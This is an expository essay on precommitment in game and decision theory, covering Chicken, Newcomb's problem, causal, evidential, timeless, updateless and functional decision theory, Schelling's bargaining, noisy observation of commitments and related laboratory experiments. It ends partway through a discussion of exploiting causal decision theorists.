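# Precommitment in contests between agents with different decision procedures

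## The contest, the players and what counts as winning

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. Suppose one driver throws her steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, so that she can no longer swerve. If he takes that as a fact and chooses what is best for him now, he swerves, and she gets her way because she gave up a choice.

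A driver in a game of chicken who throws away her steering wheel is making a precommitment, which is an act or fact that fixes an agent's later choice, or its reply to each choice of another, before the choice is due. The other driver will yield if he looks for the best move given the missing wheel. He will not yield if he decided long ago never to yield to people who throw away their wheels. If she can foresee that refusal, she has no reason to throw away her wheel. If she can't foresee it and throws the wheel away, they crash. The outcome therefore depends on his decision procedure, the rule by which an agent turns its beliefs and preferences into a choice, and on what each driver knows about the other's.

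"Duel" is an informal word for a contest like this. Theorists write instead about blackmail, bargaining, and commitment races, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to. LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment*, a wiki entry on the forum where much of the theory took shape, says that an agent that has credibly committed can force others to act differently than they otherwise would. It distinguishes formal from effective pre-commitment. Formal pre-commitment means taking a visible step, such as making a public promise, putting down a deposit or rewriting one's own source code. Effective pre-commitment needs no such step, because in a deterministic universe an agent is already committed to whatever it will in fact do, and an observer who knew enough could predict it. Throwing out the steering wheel is formal pre-commitment, but the other driver's stubbornness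 may be only effective pre-commitment, which is harder for her to see.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers distinguish decision procedures using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Robert Nozick published in 1969. It has a predictor, who forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast, instead of an ordinary opponent. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses this version. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box.

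| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

One way to evaluate each choice is by how much an agent should expect to have, given that it makes that choice. An agent that one-boxes finds box B full with probability 0.99, so it should expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 at one point, which is evidently a slip.) An agent that two-boxes finds box B full with probability 0.01, so it should expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, one-ninetieth as much. With these stakes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

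The other way starts from the fact that the money is already either in the box or not. If p is the probability that it is there, one-boxing has an expected payoff of p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing has the same expected payoff plus $1,000. Nothing the agent does now can change p, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

Both calculations are correct. They answer different questions, and the disagreement is about which of them a rational agent should be asking.

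### Five decision procedures

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the conditional expectation as its guide. Write U for utility, a for an act and o for whatever the agent has observed. An evidential agent picks the act that maximises

E[ U | A = a, O = o ].

In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) sum up evidential decision theory with the slogan that one should choose the act with the best news value. An evidential agent therefore one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because learning that it had one-boxed would be very good news.

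Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act brings about. Its agent maximises

E[ U | do(A = a), O = o ],

where "do" is an operator from Judea Pearl's work on causation. To apply it, one sets the act by hand, cuts every link from the act back to its own causes, and lets only the things downstream of the act change. In Newcomb's problem this severs the tie between the choice and the prediction, and the causal agent two-boxes. Many philosophers think that is right. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, takes Newcomb cases to support CDT, though he also credits Arif Ahmed with examples that support EDT.

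Evidential reasoning has its own problem case, the smoking lesion. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion that makes people love smoking also gives cancer to 99% of those who have it, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent values the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000. On the standard reading of the theory, an evidential agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though its choice cannot change whether it does. A causal agent smokes. The remaining three procedures came from people who wanted a procedure that recommends both taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in this one.

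The earliest was timeless decision theory (TDT), devised by Eliezer Yudkowsky. In Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) the agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the abstract computation it runs, wherever else anyone runs or simulates that computation. He explains the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Someone who sees 56,088 on the Martian display knows at once what the one on Venus shows, although no signal has passed between them. The unknown answer behaves like a common cause of both displays. In the same way, an agent's choice and an accurate prediction of it are two displays of one result. The timeless agent maximises

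Σ U(outcome) × P( this computation yields a □→ outcome | rest of the universe ),

summed over outcomes, where the arrow stands for "if it were so, this would follow". It is Pearl's surgery again, applied to the result of the computation instead of the bodily act. The agent one-boxes because the prediction changes along with the result. It smokes because the lesion does not.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) began as a guess at what TDT would turn out to be. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) imagines a program that knows its own source code and works out how each possible output would affect every world that contains a copy of it. The program never discards a world because of what it has seen. His first example is counterfactual mugging, in which an agent starts with $100 and a predictor tosses a coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the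 agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the predictor is reliable, an agent that pays on heads ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses ends with $100 either way. Dai's agent pays when the coin lands heads, whereas an agent that updates on seeing heads keeps its money.

Dai later repaired a bug. The first version chose each output separately, and so could fail to coordinate with itself. In an example from the LessWrong wiki entry on UDT, an agent sees a coin and picks $10 or $20, but receives nothing unless a simulation of it, shown the opposite face, picks the same. The first version could settle on $10. The repaired version chooses a whole policy at once, a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent might observe. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy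 f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E),

summed over possible histories E, with M(f, E) the weight the agent gives to history E if it follows f. The agent finds the best policy f\* before looking at any input, and on receiving input X it returns f\*(X).

Threats show most clearly what this means in a contest. In another example from that entry, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her, and he steals something small. A causal Alice lets it go, because revenge takes effort and the theft has already happened. If Alice is updateless, she
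carries out the threat, provided that people rarely steal from someone who would, because the policy is then worth it on average even though it leaves her worse off this time.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is the later academic statement of this family, and Yudkowsky and Soares are its authors. An FDT agent with beliefs P, a graph G of what depends on what, and observations x maximises

E[ U | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ].

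FDT intervenes on the output of a mathematical function. It treats observations as inputs to that function and does not condition on them. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they would prefer to maximise over policies, which would bring FDT very close to UDT. The remaining difference is technical, in that FDT keeps the causal surgery while Dai's version of UDT uses ordinary conditioning, as EDT does.

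MacDermott and colleagues distinguish two features that FDT combines, updatelessness and a logical notion of causation. They define updatelessness as not conditioning on what one has observed. On the logical notion of causation, changing how a program runs changes every copy of it. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, updatelessness leads an agent to take only one box even though it can see the million inside. A causal theory that chose policies without updating would do the same. The logical notion is needed for the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact psychological copy of itself. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Two causal agents defect and get $1,000 each, while two FDT agents cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

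### How an opponent can fall short

The driver who watches the wheel sail out of the window may lack one of these features, or several.

He may consider only what his choice can cause. Nothing he does now will put the wheel back, so he swerves. He does not consider that she threw it out because he is the kind of driver who swerves.

A player may update on the commitment he sees, and evidential agents are vulnerable to this too. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent takes both boxes, because once it can see the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about whether the money is there. The same reasoning applies in Chicken when it sees the other driver throw away the steering wheel. Any advantage EDT has over CDT when a prediction is hidden disappears when the other side makes its commitment visible, as people who commit in order to intimidate generally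 do.

He may treat her choice as fixed without having seen it, by working out what she will do and then looking for the best reply. The order in which agents treat each other's choices as fixed is their logical order, which can differ from the order in time. Logical order is a problem for timeless agents too. In the discussion under his 2009 post, Yudkowsky listed "who acts first" in timeless negotiation as an open problem, and said that reasoning about it quickly led to things like throwing the steering wheel out during a game of chicken.

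He may lack the computing power to model her. Dai's agent relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that nobody knows how to write, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the largest open problem in FDT may be how an agent could learn which things depend on the output of its own decision function. A driver who cannot tell whether his policy influenced her has little evidence to act on except the missing steering wheel.

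Or he may be unable to change his program, even if he sees that another would serve him better. This restriction can hurt agents with timeless programs as well as those with causal ones.

This does not make him a worse driver in every contest. She cannot intimidate an opponent who is not intelligent enough to notice the wheel.

### What counts as winning

LessWrong's *Timeless decision theory* says the whole programme is motivated by the view that rationality should be about winning, meaning that agents achieve their ends. But "winning" has at least three senses, and arguments about precommitment switch between them.

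Winning can mean getting a high payoff, getting more than the opponent, or getting more than another decision procedure would have earned in the same seat. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating twins each get a high payoff and do far better than a causal agent paired with its own twin, but neither beats the other. Beating the other player can also be worthless. In Chicken, a driver in a heavier car may break fewer bones in a crash than the driver she hit, but it would be odd to say that she had won. Each of these procedures maximises its agent's own utility, so beating the opponent matters only to an agent that cares about it.

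Most of the literature argues over how agents compare in the same seat, but it is ambiguous what "the same seat" holds constant. The two-boxer always does $1,000 better if the contents of box B are held constant, whereas the one-boxer does far better on average if only the rules of the game are, because the contents then vary with the agent. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz favours holding the contents constant. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he grants that in the transparent version nearly all one-boxers leave with a million dollars while most two-boxers leave with $1,000. He still holds that two-boxing is the rational choice, since it guarantees $1,000 more than one-boxing. He rejects the inference from "this pattern of behaviour is good for those who have it" to "this act is rational".

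Perhaps one side is evaluating acts and the other standing policies. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses the complaint that FDT is not playing the same game as CDT and EDT, and tentatively suggests calling what FDT does "commitment theory". This view has much to recommend it, but it does not settle what the driver should do once the wheel is gone, because the best act may then differ from the one the best policy requires, and he can only do one of them.

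### Fair problems

When one-boxers end up richer, causal decision theorists standardly reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. One can build problems that do. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of "alphabetical decision theory", whose followers take whichever action comes first in the alphabet. The theory does well if a predictor pays a reward to exactly those who follow it, but nobody would count that in its favour.

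Their answer is to restrict the comparison to fair problems. Informally, these are problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in that dilemma, not on the algorithm that produces the behaviour. A mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who follows EDT sets an unfair problem, as does one who pays people now for what they would do in some other dilemma. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor does not care why someone one-boxes, as long as she can predict it. Some causal decision theorists object that responding to a forecast differs from responding to an act. But people respond to forecasts of each other all the time, and a definition of fairness that excluded such responses would exclude most threats and promises.

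Yudkowsky and Soares report that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. This is weaker evidence than a proof, particularly because they invented the theory, and they admit that they cannot yet define fairness precisely. Their own difficult case is a game that penalizes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of one particular FDT agent. The payoff nominally depends only on the action, but that agent always loses because it always matches its copy, while causal and evidential agents may avoid the penalty.

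The definition of a fair problem is also hard to apply to contests between agents that can read each other. The problem stays fair if the opponent responds only to whether an agent will swerve, but an opponent who examines how the agent's decision depends on his own is responding to something closer to the agent's algorithm. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2009, when Dai produced a case in which a causal program outscored timeless ones. He replied that TDT was built for problems in which the other party's behaviour is a direct function of one's own, and that two different algorithms can face two different payoff tables when the opponent examines more than that. His claim that TDT does best within its class of problems therefore does not cover such contests.

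## How a binding commitment changes the opponent's best reply

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classical account of how a player can gain by removing its own options. He argued that in disputes over who gets more, "weakness is often strength", because a party that cannot retreat leaves the other to choose between conceding and getting nothing. The essay became the second chapter of his 1960 book, *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he thought of the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then kept seeing it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

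In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him, whereas at $16,000 he comes out $4,000 ahead. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet convinces the seller that the buyer won't go above $16,000 because the buyer would now lose money by doing so.

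### Chicken with numbers

The same thing happens in Chicken. Suppose the drivers have these payoffs, with hers first:

| | He swerves | He goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| She goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Chicken has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves.

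There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which both randomise. If he goes straight with probability p, she expects −p from swerving and (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p from going straight. These are equal when p = 1/10. By symmetry, each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in a hundred and each expects −0.1.

Now she throws out her steering wheel, which deletes the top row of the table. He can swerve and get −1 or go straight and get −10, so he swerves and she gets 1. His preferences are the same as before, but now he is sure that she will go straight, which would always have been enough to make him swerve.

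She could have kept the wheel and changed her payoffs instead. Schelling suggests, not very seriously, that the right of way belongs to the first driver who is fully and visibly insured against everything. If insurance raises her payoff from a crash to 0, going straight is better for her whatever he does, and he knows it. He can't respond by buying insurance too, because no company will sell it to him once she has hers.

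### What the commitment needs in order to work

She must be unable to undo the commitment. If he knows that she has a spare steering wheel under the seat, he can hold his course and leave her to choose between −1 and −10, and she will fit the spare and swerve. Schelling points out that the house buyer's bet has this weakness. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can threaten to sell at that price unless the third party accepts a modest sum to cancel the bet. The buyer is safer with a third party whom the seller can't reach, or one whose business depends on never renegotiating.

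He also has to see what she has done. Suppose he is looking the other way and goes straight one time in ten, as in the mixed equilibrium. Without her wheel she expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, no better than with it, and she can no longer swerve if she notices him holding his course. Schelling adds that being out of reach of messages can be an advantage if the other side knows it, since a message that never arrives can't deter someone from making a commitment.

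He also has to believe her commitment, though perhaps not very firmly. Suppose he thinks she has really lost her steering wheel with probability q, and will otherwise swerve. He expects −q from swerving and 1 − 11q from going straight, so he should swerve if q is above 1/10. Even a doubtful commitment is enough when a crash is this bad. If his payoff from a crash were −2 instead of −10, q would have to be above 1/2. Schelling thinks real obstinacy is easier to believe in than the tactical kind. For example, a man who comes to the door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

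The driver must commit before her opponent does. If he has already thrown out his steering wheel, throwing out hers guarantees a crash. Schelling imagines a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. Bargainers there would race to make the first firm offer, and two who bargained by letter might each sign one before receiving the other's.

Finally, the opponent has to respond to the incentives that the committed party thinks he has. Schelling concedes that an enraged seller might refuse the $16,000 out of spite. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) tested how far people exploit a perfect commitment. In their experiment, a proposer and a responder divided 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary version, the proposer made a final offer, and if both players were self-interested,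 the proposer should get everything. In another version, the responder could first make an irrevocable commitment to a minimum share, which the proposer could see. A self-interested responder should demand 10 euros, since the proposer then gets 2 whether he agrees or refuses.

Responders actually committed to about half, or slightly more. They were less aggressive than proposers in the ordinary version, although the two roles had equivalent incentives. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity fit the pattern best. Caution would also make sense, because a responder who demands 9 leaves the proposer only one euro better off than with no deal, and some people would give up a euro to punish greed. The commitments made agreement easier. In the late rounds, almost no money was lost to failed bargains, while the ordinary game still had significant losses.

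### Why an unbound threat is not credible

Suppose she announces that she will go straight no matter what. He then moves first, and she chooses after seeing his move. If he believes her, he swerves, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, because going straight against her plan would get him −10 instead of −1, and she is already getting her best payoff. But if he did go straight, she would swerve to get −1 instead of −10, so the equilibrium depends on a plan that she wouldn't carry out.

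Reinhard Selten's notion of subgame perfection excludes equilibria like this. A subgame is what remains of a game from a point at which the player about to move knows everything that has happened so far. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are also in equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. In a game like this one, we can find it by working backwards. She will swerve if he goes straight and go straight if he swerves, so he is choosing between payoffs of 1 and −1, and he goes straight whatever she has announced. But if she throws out the wheel before he moves, she will go straight whatever he does, so he is choosing between −10 and −1, and he swerves.

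Schelling had described the problem in 1956 without this vocabulary. Some threats, he wrote, only inform the other side of what one would want to do anyway. He was more interested in threats to do something that one would have no incentive to do either before the event or after it. A person may still want to be bound to carry out such a threat, because the threat itself deters, and the more certain the punishment is, the less likely anyone is to incur it. He compared this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which asks who was the last person able to prevent an accident. A successful commitment leaves the opponent with the last chance to prevent the punishment and makes sure the opponent knows it.

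### Commitments with an "if" in them

Throwing out the wheel is an unconditional commitment, since it fixes what she will do regardless of what he does. Sometimes this is not enough. Schelling describes a game between two players called North and East, in which North is thinking of making an advance and East would like to deter it. The following numbers, with North's payoff first, reproduce his argument:

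| | East holds back | East retaliates |
|---|---|---|
| North stays put | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| North advances | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If East commits to holding back, North advances and East gets 1. If East commits to retaliating whatever happens, both get 0. Neither moving first nor moving second helps East. East needs to commit to a rule of holding back if North stays put and retaliating if North advances. North then gets 1 by staying put and 0 by advancing, so it stays put and East gets 3. North has to learn of this threat before advancing, because retaliating after that would only hurt both of them.

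According to Schelling, the best defence is therefore to act before the other side can make the threat. If a police officer writes a car's registration number on a numbered, unerasable ticket before speaking to the driver, he has nothing to gain by threatening her. Disbelief and stubbornness can also deter a threat, but only if the other side sees them before committing itself. Being out of town when the threat arrives does not help if the sender can no longer withdraw it.

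A promise is a conditional commitment to do something that the other party wants. Like a threat, it needs binding because the person who made it may later prefer not to keep it. Schelling notes that corporations have a legal "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow money because lenders can enforce repayment. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. The prisoner would gladly promise not to inform on him, but would have no reason to keep quiet once free. Schelling suggests that the prisoner confess to something that would expose him to blackmail or, if he has nothing to confess, commit such an act in front of the kidnapper.

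Sometimes a player needs to make a threat and a promise together. In one of Schelling's games, East gets the outcome it wants only by committing to answer each of North's moves with the opposite of what it would otherwise do.

### When moving first hurts

In rock-paper-scissors, if a player visibly commits to a move, the opponent's best reply is the move that beats it, such as paper against rock. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the committed player gets −1, while a player who chooses at random expects 0. Commitment helps in Chicken because the opponent's best reply to "straight" is to swerve, which is what the committed player wants.

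The harm comes from committing to a single move. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) studies games in which the leader can commit to a set of probabilities, and the follower replies knowing the probabilities but not the resulting move. It shows that such a leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. In rock-paper-scissors, the leader can commit to playing each move a third of the time and expect a payoff of 0, as before. This requires a randomising device that the follower can inspect in advance without seeing the result, which is harder to arrange than a commitment to a single move, such as throwing the steering wheel out of the window in a game of Chicken.

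A second mover may also have an advantage because the first mover can't respond. *Competing for market shares* (2019) reports an experiment in which players took turns investing to win a share of a market. Some first movers invested little, hoping their opponents would do the same. The second movers tended to invest more than those first movers did, and earned considerably more.

### Commitments that the opponent sees imperfectly

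A driver usually has some chance of being mistaken about what he saw. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight amount of noise in observing the first mover's choice eliminates the first mover's advantage. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example by computer. A leader and a follower each choose S or C, after Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who modelled competition between firms. The leader's payoff comes first:

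| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the leader and follower choose simultaneously, C is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is also C, and each gets 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice before choosing, the leader can play S. The follower's best reply is then S, and the leader gets 5.

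Suppose instead that the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time, and that the leader is certain to play S. A follower who knows this will treat any report of C as a mistake, and will play S whatever the report. But then the leader could switch to C and get 6, so there is no equilibrium in which the leader is certain to play S. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both play C, and the leader loses its advantage. The same argument holds if the report is wrong only one time in a million.

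Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. Bagwell's game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays S 99% of the time and C 1% of the time. A report of C is then as likely to be true as false, since 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99 × 0.01. The follower always plays S after a report of S, and plays S about 49% of the time after a report of C, which makes the leader indifferent between S and C. The leader's expected payoff is about 4.99, almost as much as with perfect observation. The commitment keeps its value because the leader sometimes plays C, which gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the report.

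Van Damme and Hurkens showed that the game has an equilibrium of this kind whenever the noise is small, and they proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that favours it. Turocy points out that Bagwell had also noticed such equilibria. In Turocy's calculations, the equilibrium in which the leader mostly plays S exists as long as the report is right at least three-quarters of the time. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, obtained a weaker result for games with more players. Except in games whose payoffs coincide in special ways, at least one subgame perfect outcome of the noiseless game survives a little noise, but it need not be the one a given leader wants.

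A related problem arises if the follower has to pay to observe the leader's move. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Várdy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, even a small observation cost leads to the same payoffs as if the follower couldn't see the move at all. A follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, so the leader has no reason to commit. However, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that when the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy, there is a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

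Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin, using a game with the same structure. The leader earned 4.80 marks if both players chose S and 3.20 if both chose C. Each student kept one role for five rounds and never met the same partner twice. There were 20 leaders and 20 followers at each of three levels of accuracy. In the noisy versions, drawing a numbered chip from an urn determined whether the follower received a true report or a false one, and everyone knew the odds. Huck and Müller later ran a ten-round session with another 22 people. These are the numbers of leaders who chose S:

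| Accuracy of the report | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 99% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 90% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 90%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

At 90% accuracy, play in the first round roughly fit Bagwell's argument. With experience, leaders moved towards S, because followers mostly believed the report. Across the noisy sessions, followers who received a report of S replied with C in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5%), compared with 10.4% of cases when followers knew for certain that the leader had chosen S.

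This is good evidence that people don't ignore a slightly unreliable signal, although the equilibrium without randomising requires them to. It is weaker evidence for the mixed equilibrium, because followers received few of the reports of C that would show whether they were randomising as predicted. Huck and Müller also expect that leaders with more than two options might keep only part of their advantage. Even with perfect observation, leaders chose C 23% of the time, and Huck and Müller suspect that some of them were bored.

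Morgan and Várdy found that commitment regains its value in their model too if the players are only boundedly rational. A leader may therefore have more power over a follower who believes what he sees than over one who reasons perfectly about what the leader must have done.

### The opponent this account assumes

In all these models the follower does two things. He updates his beliefs on what he has observed, and then he picks the act with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. If c is the leader's commitment, s the signal he receives and a his own act, he maximises

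Σ P(c | s) × U(c, a),

summed over the possible commitments. Even Bagwell's follower does this. He ignores the report only because he was already certain of the leader's choice, so no report could change his mind. Causal and evidential agents both fit the description in Chicken once the wheel is gone.

Real adversaries may not respond to a commitment as the theory predicts. *Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of Schelling, argues that his approach led him to misrepresent the bargaining over Cuba and Vietnam. The laboratory results suggest that people often respond roughly as predicted, but that they also care about how the other side has treated them.

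A driver with exactly the payoffs in the table, who has never bound himself to anything, might still go straight at anyone who throws away a steering wheel. The classical account can describe him as having committed earlier, as caring about something other than the stated payoffs, or as making a mistake. Subgame perfection rules out his policy, because once the other driver's wheel is gone, he is choosing −10 over −1. An updateless agent might choose that policy anyway if it expected other drivers to foresee it and keep their wheels.

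## What binding adds for each decision procedure

An updateless driver who goes straight even at opponents who have thrown away their steering wheels does not need to throw away his own. A driver who decides case by case could be as stubborn only by binding himself beforehand, perhaps at some expense. The value an agent places on a binding device measures the gap between what it will choose when the time comes and what it would like to fix now.

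### The hitchhiker and the coin

The standard example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. The driver can't enforce this once they arrive, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

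Once in the city, a causal agent gains nothing by paying. An evidential agent doesn't pay either, because it already knows it is safe, and paying would be evidence only that it was $1,000 poorer. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. If she judges true and false promises equally well, an agent that won't pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. An agent that will pay expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. A contract signed in the desert and enforceable in the city would be worth the difference, $979,010, to a causal or an evidential agent. An FDT agent would pay nothing for the contract. It hands over the $1,000 without one, because the driver's judgement depends on what its decision function will return in the city.

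Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine offering a causal agent two contracts. One binds it to take a single box in Newcomb's problem and comes into force before the predictor makes her forecast. The other binds it not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem and comes into force before any cancer spreads. The agent signs the Newcomb contract, which raises its expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,000. It rejects the smoking contract because it would lose $1,000 worth of pleasure without lowering its risk of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the two problems differ in a way that matters to the decision, although in both the act comes too late to affect the million. A causal decision theorist can agree and still two-box when there is no contract, because the contract is what influenced the predictor.

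Evidential agents need binding when they are about to learn something that would change their choice. In Newcomb's problem, they need no contract to take only box B if it is opaque. If it is transparent, they would pay not to see inside, because they would take both boxes once they saw the contents.

Counterfactual mugging, in which Dai's agent pays $100 on heads because it might have won $10,000 on tails, shows how the value of binding changes over time. Before anything has happened, a commitment to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950 to an agent that would otherwise refuse. If the predictor never errs and foresees any commitment the agent will make, the commitment has these values at different times:

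| When the agent could commit | Causal agent | Evidential agent | Updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $4,950 | $4,950 | $0 |
| After the prediction, before seeing the coin | −$50 | $4,950 | $0 |
| After seeing heads | −$100 | −$100 | $0 |

After the prediction, a causal agent can no longer influence whether it gets the $10,000, so committing only gives it an even chance of losing $100. An evidential agent still commits, because doing so is evidence that the predictor expected it to pay. The updateless agent's column is all zeros because the agent would pay on heads anyway. Timeless decision theory, as Yudkowsky first described it, conditions on the rest of the universe, including a coin the agent has already seen. A timeless agent of this kind would therefore also gain by committing before the toss.

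### A causal agent that rewrites itself

The ability to edit its own program may not give a causal agent all the binding it needs. *Is CDT with precommitment enough*, a question posted on LessWrong in 2024, reports an argument that nobody needs a new decision theory, because one can follow CDT and precommit to whatever these problems require. An objection in the same discussion is that one can easily frame Newcomb's problem so that the agent never gets a chance to precommit.

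Even when a causal agent can bind itself, it does so only if it expects this to cause a better outcome. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine a causal agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1, it is copied at time 2, each copy can rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4. At time 1 the agent makes itself a cooperator, because this causes its future copy to cooperate too, and 2 is better than 1. If it doesn't get that chance, it won't make itself a cooperator at time 3, because its edits can no longer affect the copy and defecting is better whatever the copy does. It makes this choice even though its preferences haven't changed and it knows that its copy is reasoning in exactly the same way.

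A causal agent that can rewrite itself at time t will generally choose a program that does whatever would have been best by causal reasoning as of t. Forum users call this successor "son of CDT". It does well in Newcomb-like problems that begin after t and badly in those that began before t.

Soares and Fallenstein show how an opponent could exploit this. In their Retro Blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of the original source code of a rich artificial agent. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself so that it would never pay, and he knows about this chance. If the original code would lead the agent to take it, he can work that out and will leave the agent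 alone.

The causal agent declines the rewrite. The researcher is studying the old code, and nothing the agent does now can change what he finds there. If he concludes that the agent would refuse to pay, he won't release the virus, and the rewrite is unnecessary. If he concludes that it would pay, he will release the virus, and paying $100 million is better than refusing and losing $150 million. An agent sure that he will reach the second conclusion would pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

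The agent wouldn't benefit from an earlier chance to rewrite itself, even before the researcher obtained its code, because he would still be reading the original version. The limit on binding therefore depends on when the predictor's information dates from, which may be long before the prediction. A causal agent binds itself only where doing so can affect that information.

The agent might be able to follow the commitments it would have made before it existed. That would cover copies made from a common original, since a commitment at the source would have reached them all, but not two agents that arrived at the same program independently. Yudkowsky and Soares mention two species that each discover the same decision theory, with no common cause that a commitment could have influenced.

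People may not need to worry about this. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* argues that practically nobody has been modelled closely enough for a predictor to know whether they would one day adopt a general policy of keeping such commitments. That seems right, but a predictor that has a program's original code may be able to know this about the program.

### Selling boxes to a causal buyer

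*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who can make money from a causal agent without threatening it. She offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both think her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he can't randomize his choice in a way that she can't predict.

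The box the buyer chooses contains $3 only if the seller predicted wrongly, which has probability 0.25, so he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 on average. An evidential buyer therefore buys neither box. A causal buyer reasons that the money is already in place. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted neither. Box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he too believes that the box is probably empty.

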